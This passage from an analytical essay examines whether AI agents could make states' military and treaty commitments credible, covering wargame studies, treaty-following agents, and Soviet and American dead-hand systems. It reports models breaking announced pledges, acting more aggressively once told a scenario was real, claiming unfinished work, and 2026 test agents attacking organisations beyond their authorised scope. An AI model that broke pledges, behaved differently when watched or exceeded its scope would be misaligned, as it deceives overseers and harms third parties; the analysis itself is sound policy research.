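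The sentence changed the models' reasons as well as their scores. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian victims had the most influence on 12 with it. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and his sentence is a much blunter hint than a careful inspector would give. But a rival that tests a state's agent in mock crises has to worry that the agent would be more aggressive in a real one. If the state uses the agent to make a threat, the same effect could make the agent look less willing to retaliate than it is.

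### Whether agents keep their own commitments

In Payne's games, each model announced a move before privately choosing one, and was free to bluff. The announcement and the action matched about 70% of the time. When the stakes were low, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4's moves matched its announcements, but once it was choosing moves in the nuclear range, it usually escalated further than it had announced. An opponent that had learned to trust its announcements early in a game would usually have underestimated how far it would go in that range.

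*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied announcements in simpler games. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits the bill equally, so each person is tempted to order something expensive. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in this game. It did so 15.3% of the time in the weakest link game, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from zero in the weakest link game to 61.9% in another game.

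In the games with the most broken announcements, the break was already in the agent's private plan more than 90% of the time. The breaks were not always harmful. In the diner's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick nearly always announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. This would still be a problem for a state, because a rival can't plan around pledges that the agent breaks helpfully in one setting and harmfully in the next.

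*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, found that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios. It assigned the models their promises, so the figure is weaker evidence of whether a model keeps a promise of its own. In both studies, the games often rewarded breaking a promise and never penalised it. The studies measure models' default behaviour, and a developer who trained a model specifically to keep its pledges might do better.

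Models can also break a pledge by misunderstanding it. In an exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Claude model described mutual defection as cooperation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents whose replies rely on abilities they lack, and cites other research in which agents claimed to have finished work they had not. So neither the state nor its rival should treat an agent's account of its own policy as evidence of that policy.

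### Agents outside their authorised scope

A promise of restraint also depends on the agent staying within the limits its principal has set. Several events in 2026 showed that developers could not yet ensure this. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored.

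Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in a full simulation. It attacked targets outside its task without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government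 tests*. The testers had switched off OpenAI's separate cyber filters for both models.

Most of these cases come from cybersecurity tests, where agents have powerful tools and a reason to look for ways around obstacles. A ministry could give its agent far fewer tools. But no government or company had ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a rival would have to allow for a state's agent also acting without orders. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a government had ordered its agent's action, and might assume the worst.

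### Evidence in favour of trained agents

Language models have become much better at interpreting legal texts. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court case for law students. The arguments received average to superior scores, with a few close to perfect, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In a simulated war crimes appeal, precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings but sympathetic portrayals of the defendant did not, which made it more like law students than professional judges. The longest text that a model can take in has also grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, so an agent could process an entire treaty each time it makes a decision.

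Some of the limits that models follow seem stable. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, all five answers agreed 99% of the time, and nearly every answer was no. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in any of their escalation scenarios. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out nuclear war, and GPT-5.2 reached it only when a random accident built into the simulation escalated a less severe choice.

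Yet the same Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched strikes in Touchent's board game. These are different versions in very different tests, but they suggest that a limit can hold in one setting and fail in another. A state could put hard-coded checks around a trained model, so that the model interprets the situation but cannot carry out certain actions whatever it concludes. These checks make the limits on its actions much more dependable, except when they rely on the model to classify the situation.

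People, the usual alternative to AI agents, are not consistent either. Officials breach treaties that their governments sincerely mean to keep, because of weak administration, a bad organisational culture or abuses by junior staff. Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to human experts, so their results do not show whether officials would answer more consistently than the models did.

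Some officials refuse improper orders, which gives people one advantage over machines in keeping a promise of restraint. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. A government that replaces its officials with an AI agent therefore loses whatever reluctance they would have shown, and has to build a dependable substitute into the agent. The same reluctance is a reason to doubt that officials would carry out a threat of retaliation.

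## Precommitted restraint by agents that refuse

Precommitted restraint is a policy of refusing certain actions even when the principal orders them. It is the simplest job for a precommitted agent, which keeps the promise by doing nothing. Two recent proposals apply this idea to states. One would have a state's agents obey a treaty, and the other is about how a country far ahead in AI could convince its rivals that it will not destroy them.

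### Agents that obey a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi proposed that states build agents that follow their principals' instructions except where an action would violate a designated treaty. They call the text that the agents follow an AI-guiding treaty. It could be much longer than an ordinary treaty, because agents can search a long document quickly. Negotiators could write separate obligations for a single military base or undersea cable, or rules that take effect only if some new technology arrives. The text would not have to be legally binding, since two governments could sign a joint statement and have their agents treat it as law.

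In Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal, the treaty acts as a technical limit on the goals an agent may accept and the means it may use. They do not expect the agents to respect the law or fear punishment. An agent that only weighed sanctions against the benefits of a breach would break the treaty whenever the benefits were greater. The agent therefore has to judge an action by whether it is lawful, not by what would happen to its government if someone found out.

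They think such agents could rescue two kinds of agreement. The first is a promise by a leading country to share the benefits of AI. Lagging countries may expect the leader to break the promise once the gap has grown, which is Powell's problem of the rising state again. Agents that automatically hand over the agreed share would make the promise harder to break.

The other is any agreement that needs intrusive inspections. Inspectors who can see enough to catch a breach can usually see military secrets too, and this has caused arms control agreements to fail. If a state's agents refuse to breach the treaty, inspectors have less reason to watch everything the state does with them.

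But the rival still has to check that the agents are built to refuse. Governments could publish the treaty text and their agents' standing instructions, but Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that they would still have to prove that the agents run on those instructions and continue to do so. Inspectors would examine the state's software and computers instead of its conduct. This helps if the state mainly wants to hide its conduct, such as where its submarines patrol, but much less if it mainly wants to hide the software.

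### Henchmen

A state that uses agents with no such limits may find it harder to make credible promises than it does today. Maas and Olasunkanmi call agents "henchmen" if they are loyal to their government but indifferent to law. A henchman breaks a treaty whenever it judges that the breach would help its government. It doesn't need an order, so the government can truthfully deny having given one.

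Officials sometimes do this too, but they have more reasons to hesitate. Besides any moral reluctance, they may fear prosecution, foreign sanctions or losing their careers if the political mood changes. They also leak to the press. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, is less likely to expose a breach, and may be better at hiding who was behind it.

If an agent breaches a commitment on its own, rivals may blame an honest government for something it never ordered. A government that wants to be believed must therefore show both that it will not order a breach and that its agents will not commit one unprompted. Outsiders make this harder because they can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads.

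Part of the case for treaty-following agents is therefore that they would fix a problem that AI agents create. A state could avoid some of this problem by leaving sensitive operations to people, but it would then work more slowly than rivals that use agents for them.

### Which agents the treaty would have to cover

A treaty could cover only the agents that a government uses for certain tasks, all of the government's agents, or every agent operating on its territory. Maas and Olasunkanmi mostly analyse the first option, but note that a government could evade such a treaty by routing the forbidden task through another department's agent.

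The broadest version best meets the condition that no other system can do what the agent refuses to do. Otherwise, a defence contractor's agent or a commercial one that anybody can rent could take the refused action. Companies cannot sign treaties, so governments would have to pass laws requiring private agents to comply, accept responsibility for those that do not, or use their own agents to police them. The rival would then rely on the government to police its own companies, sometimes against the government's interests.

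### How an agent would read the text

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 already sets out rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter can turn to records of the negotiations. The Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so Maas and Olasunkanmi see no bar to an agent applying these rules to its own conduct, though its readings would bind nobody else.

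When a treaty has two reasonable readings, an agent could look for the best one, as a neutral judge would, or for a defensible one that helps its government, as a government lawyer would. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to want agents that lean at least a little towards the lawyer, so two states' agents could follow the same treaty and behave differently. They think the parties might tolerate small differences, but a rival that depends on the promise needs to know beforehand which reading the agent will adopt. Training can make the bias worse, because models that learn from human approval tend to tell people what they want to hear. Such an agent might accept a far-fetched account of the facts if it made its government's order lawful.

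The evidence can also be corrupted. Because the parties' later practice affects what a treaty means, a government could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. Something similar has already happened with news. Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could consult only authenticated records.

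A sophisticated agent might even conclude that the treaty does not apply to it, because treaties bind states and it is neither a state nor an official. The parties could close this gap by naming the agents in the treaty.

The Convention also lets the parties give terms a special meaning, so they could write their own rules of interpretation and set up an arbitral panel to settle hard cases. This would make the agent's readings easier to predict. The panel could also change the agent's policy after activation, but openly and by a procedure both states had accepted, unlike a quiet override by one of them.

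### What enforces the refusal

The basic design relies on the agent's own written reasoning to stop a breach. Osmond and Jego (2026) object in *Mind The Gap* that this is not a structural constraint. A language model produces likely text, and a government that relies on its reasoning is hoping the text will be a refusal. They prefer access controls, which determine what systems an agent can reach, and sandboxing, which runs it in a closed environment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) starts from a similar position, that agreements involving agents need enforcement that prevents a breach whether or not the agent is willing to comply.

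Their objection is strong against the basic design, which Maas and Olasunkanmi do not claim is the most robust. Access controls, though, fail to protect unlisted targets, just like the short program in the power grid example. They also give a rival little assurance, because the government's own engineers administer them, so they restrain the agent but not the government.

### Who answers for the agent

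If an agent still does something the treaty forbids, it is unclear under current law whether anyone has broken the treaty. The agent is not a legal person, and lawyers disagree about whether its acts count as the acts of its state. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider several ways to close this gap. States could negotiate a special liability regime, as they did for objects launched into space, but that would be slow. Making agents legal persons under international law would be counterproductive, because it would separate them from the states whose promises they are supposed to keep.

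Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer to treat agents as having no legal personality and to attribute what they do to the state. Under rules set out in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body, a state is responsible for actors that depend on it completely, that follow its instructions or operate under its control, or whose conduct it adopts as its own. An agent that runs on a ministry's computers and follows a ministry's prompts seems to fit. However, according to the Commission's commentary, an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that people choose, configure and deploy the agent, which may be enough. The safest course is to write into the treaty that each state is responsible for its agents.

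One test of control is whether the state can halt an operation that is under way. Precommitment requires the state to give up its power to override the agent, but a state that precommits to restraint can keep the power to switch the agent off. Switching off a refusing agent breaks no promise, because an agent that is off cannot attack. The rival only has to worry about a switch that removes the refusal, or about a second system that was never built to refuse. Switching off an agent meant to retaliate, however, cancels the threat.

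### Removing the option

Patell and Guest consider a more extreme situation, in which the United States obtains AI so powerful that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure this is possible, but fear of it might lead rivals to start a war to prevent it. They call using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and they define restraint as a strategy of not trampling others even when it would be easy. They recommend that the United States consider restraint because it would help the country avoid a terrible war, regardless of its effect on rivals.

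The strongest form of restraint they describe is a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that makes trampling very hard or impossible later. The guarantee could limit an AI system's capabilities, so that it cannot design a devastating weapon or carry out a crippling cyberattack. Developers would have to remove or suppress these abilities deliberately, since they may emerge as systems improve in general. The guarantee could instead limit the system's propensities, so that it can do these things but refuses to, even for its operator.

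A modest step towards such refusals is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications such as OpenAI's. Officials could change the text later, so Patell and Guest treat it mainly as a signal. The government could strengthen the signal by requiring a public process for changes, auditing any removal of the principle, and limiting who can use models without it. A specification would be a full guarantee only if every American system reliably refused to help with trampling, and developers do not yet know how to achieve that. Special hardware might one day prevent chips from running systems with certain capabilities, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

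Even a perfect refusal would leave three gaps, the most awkward of which is invention. A system that would never attack anyone might still discover a material or develop software that people could turn into a weapon. Extending the refusal to all such research would rule out a great deal of useful science. Patell and Guest offer no real solution, and accept that the loss might be too great to accept.

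The rival would also need to believe that the systems it knows about contain the guarantee, and it would need evidence that nobody had trained the refusals away since the last inspection. It would then have to believe that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the whole country, which few governments would welcome.

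AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and a successor may not inherit the refusal. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard to engineer. It would also be risky, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and the same method could preserve bad principles as easily as good ones.

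### When the prize outgrows the penalty

A state that cannot remove its option to trample a rival can try to attach a penalty to doing so. Patell and Guest use a simple model in which a state gains V from exploiting its advantage and loses m if it does so. The penalty restrains an aggressive government only if m is at least as large as V. The power shift problem applies here because V can grow. A penalty of 50 is enough to restrain a government that stands to gain 40, but not if AI later raises the gain to 400, and the rival can work this out in advance.

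This problem is severe for audience costs. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country benefits, and a state that dominates the world has less reason to care what other governments think. Patell and Guest therefore look at more concrete penalties, such as an escrow, in which the state hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. Aggressive and peaceful governments both want to avoid being attacked and would pay into the escrow equally readily, so the rival learns nothing about the government's intentions from the deposit. The escrow works only if it makes trampling unprofitable.

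If the state recovers its deposited assets on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the state can use while somebody else holds it, such as AI chips in a country over which it has little control. The state would run its programs on the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. Another option is to return the deposit only some years after the state reaches an agreed level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

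The right size of the deposit is harder to set, because the power shift problem applies to it too. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. A powerful state might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy it at the first sign of a breach, so the state would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time. Chips suit this arrangement best, but they age quickly, so the state would have to keep replacing them and could shrink the penalty by not doing so.

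The type shift problem is that what a government wants can change. In the model, a rival loses c if it starts a preventive war and V_B if the other state tramples it. The rival stays at peace only if the chance that a peaceful government turns aggressive is at most c/V_B. If c is 10 and V_B is 100, it tolerates a chance of up to 10%. Patell and Guest suspect that rivals would assume a much higher chance than that, because great power may change the people who hold it. They suggest continuous diplomacy as a partial remedy, since it gives the rival fresh evidence about the current leaders.

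This formula assumes that a government that turns aggressive will trample. If the penalty is larger than what even an aggressive government would gain by trampling, a change of leaders does no harm. The danger then comes only from leaders who value dominance more than anyone expected when the states set the penalty.

A refusing agent deals with changing intentions more directly, because its policy stays the same when the leaders change. But the new leaders inherit the computers, the weights and the engineers, so the agent gives the rival, at most, the time those leaders would need to replace it.

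### Weapons that only respond, and assets that fail after a first strike

Patell and Guest also discuss active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. These are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as being able to fire only after an enemy has attacked. They would be a foreclosure guarantee for weapons. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, because they stop an individual from using one without authorisation but do not stop the military as a whole.

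Rivals would need to be confident that the limits were real and that the state was not building ordinary weapons to replace the limited ones. The shields would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, or the state could attack with the rest. The shields would also have to resist deception by the state's own commanders, who could fake an attack to unlock them, and by an enemy, who could conceal an attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would be tempted to propose a trigger that it secretly knew how to fake.

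A simpler limit avoids some of these problems. A missile could disable itself if it entered a certain country's airspace, which only requires it to track its location. But a missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace cannot be used to retaliate against that rival. Geographic limits therefore suit weapons that a state does not need for deterrence.

Under automatic degradation, some of a state's own assets lock up or decay if credible evidence shows that it has struck first, which reverses the logic of active shields. In one example, a switch cuts the power to important military data centres. The United Nations' 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme had a similar structure. If a party to the deal formally complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

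This design gives an enemy a reason to forge evidence of a first strike, because the forgery would disable its opponent. Patell and Guest think that jamming a signal is often easier than forging an authenticated one, which would make automatic degradation harder to fool than active shields. They add that the reverse may be true of physical sensors such as radar, where creating a false alarm could be easier than hiding a real attack.

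If the state kept a way to halt the punishment, it could also halt it after a real first strike. Without one, a false alarm could be disastrous. Locking the assets temporarily instead of destroying them would make mistakes less harmful, but it would also reduce the penalty. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of these measures today, and say it is far from obvious that it should. They describe the measures as ideas for a time when the risk of preventive war is much greater.

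### Why doubt about the lead helps

A promise of restraint is hardest to make credible when the rival is certain that the leading state will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Real rivals are probably less sure. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the United States would use it against them. Rivals may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to hold until they do.

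The type shift formula can show how much these doubts matter. Suppose again that the rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from being trampled, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10%. If the rival is sure that the other state will gain the advantage and thinks there is a 30% chance of abuse, it attacks unless the other state brings that chance down to 10%. Now suppose the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the other state gets it. The risk of being trampled is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5%, and the rival stays at peace without further reassurance. It would do so even if it put the chance of abuse at 40%.

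Reassurance can also backfire by making a rival think the state is more likely to gain the advantage. Patell and Guest warn that measures such as new oversight rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that these weapons are close. Suppose such a rule cut the rival's estimate of the chance that the state would abuse the advantage from 30% to 25%, but doubled its estimate of the chance that the state would gain it from 25% to 50%. The overall risk would rise from 7.5% to 12.5%, and the rival would attack.

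### A promise about nuclear command

Suppose the leading state promises never to use AI for cyberattacks on the networks its rival uses to control its nuclear weapons. Both states could benefit, because a rival that expects to lose contact with its missiles at the start of a war may keep them on high alert or let local commanders decide whether to fire them, and either choice endangers both states.

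The promise has to cover spying as well as sabotage, because an intruder who is only spying on a command network may have the same access as one who is about to disable it, and the rival cannot tell them apart. The agents should therefore refuse to enter these networks at all, which means the state gives up some valuable intelligence.

The agents also have to recognise the networks. The rival will not want to hand over a list, since an attacker could use it to find them. It could instead register a much larger set of addresses, with the command systems hidden among them. The state could install a filter that blocks every registered address, and train its agents to refuse when an unregistered system looks like it might be part of nuclear command. If the agents refuse even when the chance is small, they will also turn down many operations that the promise allows.

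The promise has to cover every agent that could carry out an attack, including those of intelligence agencies and contractors. Human hackers would remain free to try, as they are now, so the promise is only worth something to the rival if AI makes attacks much more likely to succeed. An agent that refuses to enter the rival's networks could still find flaws in a commercial program that those networks use, and a human team could exploit them. If the agents refused to look for flaws in that program, the state could not use them to protect its own copies.

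Inspection is unusually hard here. Letting the rival study the agents would reveal how the state carries out its other cyber operations too. Tracking large data centres might reveal a secret effort to train a new model, but running a copy of an existing model with the refusal removed takes far less hardware. The rival could build a mock command network and test whether the agents refuse to enter it, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently in a real operation.

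A breach would not be obvious either. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that a cyberattack on a protected target does not prove that AI agents were involved or show whose they were. Automatic penalties are therefore a poor fit, because a third country could trigger them by attacking the rival's network. After an incident, the leading state could open its agents' activity logs to a neutral investigator. The logs might show that the agents it had declared were not responsible, but they could not rule out an attack by agents it had hidden.

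Because of these gaps, the promise cannot make the rival certain, and its effect depends on what the rival would otherwise do. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units of value if it lost control of its nuclear weapons, 10 if it fought a preventive war, and 2 if it kept its missiles on high alert, which would remove the danger. If it thinks there is a 7.5% chance of a successful AI attack on its command network, its expected loss from doing nothing is 7.5, so it will raise the alert but not start a war. A promise that halves the risk to 3.75% does not change this choice. The rival lowers the alert only if the promise brings the risk to 2% or less, a cut of almost three quarters.

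The leading state also has to accept the policy's consequences in the worst case. If its leaders came to believe that the rival was about to launch by mistake, they might want to disable the rival's launch system, and their agents would refuse.

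## Precommitted threats by agents that retaliate

Unlike a refusing agent, a retaliating agent has to act, often when its own government would rather it did not. A precommitted threat is a policy of carrying out a punishment once a trigger is met, whatever the government then wants. The trigger is an observed condition, such as a nuclear explosion on the state's territory. Strategists worked out the logic of such threats for nuclear weapons decades ago, and the Soviet Union built a system that came close to following it.

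### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND research institute, described the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* (passage reprinted in Kahn, 2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, linked by a computer to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

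According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of Kahn's work, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The doomsday machine meets the first three criteria very well. Kahn wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, it looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack on the United States.

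He rejected it because nobody could control it well enough. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people and nobody could intervene, though that is also what makes its threat credible. Even if leaders could control it reliably, he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals that much power over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

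Kahn also considered using the machine against lesser provocations. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer with extensive information about world affairs would blow up the world if it found a violation. This version is closer to a modern AI agent, since it would have to interpret events as well as detect explosions. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine with its own code, and the first rule of each code would probably forbid the other side to have such a machine.

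Kahn's third device, the Homicide Pact Machine, would make any failure of deterrence end in automatic mutual destruction. An AI agent that launched an ordinary nuclear arsenal at another nuclear power would be a device of this kind. Kahn thought the Homicide Pact Machine had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

He expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine, partly because both had so much to lose, but he was less confident about other countries. Wohlstetter quotes his warning that a state might one day have advanced weapons and still be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

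### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's alternative was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener takes a step that creates some risk of war and does not fully control whether the war happens. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) presents this as a key argument for why nuclear threats might work outside self-defence. It might be rational for a state to raise the risk of nuclear war with a state that can strike back, even though starting one would be irrational.

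Suppose a defender values a disputed province at 5, a challenger values it at 3, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The defender cannot credibly threaten certain war, because it would lose 100 to save 5. It can credibly threaten a step that carries a 4% chance of war, if that step would save the province, because its expected loss is only 4. The challenger should then stay out, because it would risk an expected loss of 4 to gain 3. The threat works only if the risk is above 3%, so that it deters the challenger, and below 5%, so that the defender is willing to run it. If the challenger valued the province at 6, no level of risk would meet both conditions, which is why the side that cares more tends to win.

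The risk can also build up over time. If each day of occupation brings a 1% chance of war, the total risk reaches 26% after 30 days, and the challenger can stop the increase by leaving. This makes the method suitable for forcing a withdrawal as well as for preventing an invasion.

An AI agent could run such a lottery with exact odds, whereas in a real crisis neither side knows how large the risk is. The rival would still have to believe that the lottery was honest and that the agent would act if the draw required it. In the example, the upper limit of 5% exists because the defender must be willing to run the risk when the time comes. A state that had irrevocably handed the decision to an agent would not need to be willing at that point, so a challenger that cared less could still win.

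The risk of war deters a rival only if it depends on what the rival does. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that a nuclear arsenal must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use and never work otherwise. A weapon that might go off even when nobody has crossed a red line gives the target little reason to comply. In the example, a machine that starts a war 4% of the time after an invasion and 2% of the time without one adds only two percentage points of risk for an invader. Deterrence requires three, so the challenger invades, and both sides still face the 2% baseline risk.

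### Perimeter

The Soviet Dead Hand system, officially named Perimeter, went on combat duty in 1985, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, the colonel who perfected it. The Soviets feared a decapitating strike, which would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. In that event, Perimeter's command missiles would fly over the country and send launch orders directly to the missile silos. The Independent reported that during a test on 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched a communications rocket and an SS-18 missile take off 40 minutes apart.

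Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the steps leading to a Soviet launch order. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out such an order. If an attack seemed to be under way, the leaders could issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch on its own, but only after the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Sensors for radiation, seismic shock and air pressure supplied much of the evidence.

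A few duty officers in a bunker made the final decision to launch. According to an account posted on Daily Kos (2009), they had the authority to launch once they had confirmed three things on a checklist: that the system was on, that they had lost contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Only the gathering of evidence and the relaying of the order were automated.

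It is harder to establish whether the Soviets ever removed those people, because the witnesses contradict one another. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected interviews with former officials for the Pentagon. In December 1992, Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for missile control systems, told them that a system was in place that would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders were dead. He said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button, but that it was switched off and the Soviets would have activated it only in a crisis.

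Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed this automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it was "never realized". A third witness, General Danilevich, said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

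Soviet documents are more consistent with Surikov's and Danilevich's accounts. Podvig concludes from them that the leadership discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but that the system never operated automatically. He also says that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had.

At least some commanders wanted to remove the officers from the launch decision because they worried that the operators might have pangs of conscience, as a theorist of commitment would expect, according to a Kirkus Reviews notice of David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. Yarynich gave them some grounds for this worry. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that when asked what he would do alone in the bunker, he could not say whether he would launch. Because officers could decline to act, Perimeter was not a precommitted agent. The Americans also could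 not inspect it.

### Why the Soviets kept it secret

A doomsday machine can't deter an enemy that doesn't know it exists. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* made this point two decades before Perimeter existed, yet the Soviets told nobody about the system. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

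The Soviets kept the system secret partly because they were secretive about everything and feared that the Americans would disable a system they knew about. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), was more interested in another reason, that they had also built it to deter themselves. Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of his sources, said the aim was to cool down the "hotheads" (quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). Leaders who were sure somebody would retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch at the first alarm.

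Suppose the Soviet leaders count launching on a false alarm as a loss of 100, and losing the ability to retaliate against a real attack as a loss of 20. They should launch at once if they think the chance that the alarm is real is above 100/120, or 83%. If Perimeter would preserve most of their ability to retaliate, so that waiting during a real attack is a loss of 4 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 100/104, or 96%. Perimeter can have this effect even if the Americans don't know about it, as long as the Soviet leaders know about it and trust it.

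The self-deterrence reading fits the procedures Podvig describes, under which Soviet leaders would normally wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch. It fits less well with Surikov's testimony. He said that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. If he was right, Perimeter had not reassured the people it was meant to reassure. The self-deterrence reading also comes largely from a man who helped to build the system, speaking decades later. Reassurance was probably one of Perimeter's purposes, but there is little evidence of how much calmer the system made anyone.

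The Soviets considered making the threat public. Podvig reports an idea from the 1980s to switch Perimeter to automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notify the adversary. This would have been a full precommitted threat, at least for the length of the crisis, but the idea did not win enough support in the leadership. The Americans would have had only Moscow's word that the switch had happened, when a bluff would have been most useful. They were quite sceptical of the Soviet pledge in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

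### An American dead hand

In 2019, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019) reports their argument that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and give the order. They suggested that the country might need to build an AI system "with predetermined response decisions" that could do all of this itself. Their alternatives included stronger forces for retaliating after an attack, a willingness to strike pre-emptively on warning, and placing nuclear weapons near rivals' borders to push them into negotiating.

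Unlike Perimeter, their system would have chosen the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat, so it might have launched before any bomb had exploded. Early warnings are much less certain than explosions on a country's own soil, which are difficult to fake or mistake. The American system would therefore have given up the delay that, on the reassuring reading, was the purpose of the Soviet one.

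Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, told Field that algorithms for early warning would have to learn from simulated data, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. He also worried that people supervising such a system would trust it too readily. His main objection was that the United States does not need it, because the government is confident that its forces could survive an attack and retaliate. If so, losing a few minutes matters less. Lowther and McGiffin point out that a second strike comes only after a first, but launching earlier would not stop the incoming missiles either. The AI system would help only if it deterred an attack that the existing forces would not. Lowther and McGiffin's case is strongest if those forces, or the leaders who command them, might not survive.

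Russia's system may still be in service. A mistaken reading by it could cause an accidental nuclear launch, according to an analysis excerpted by Russia Matters.

### Threats that protect a conquest

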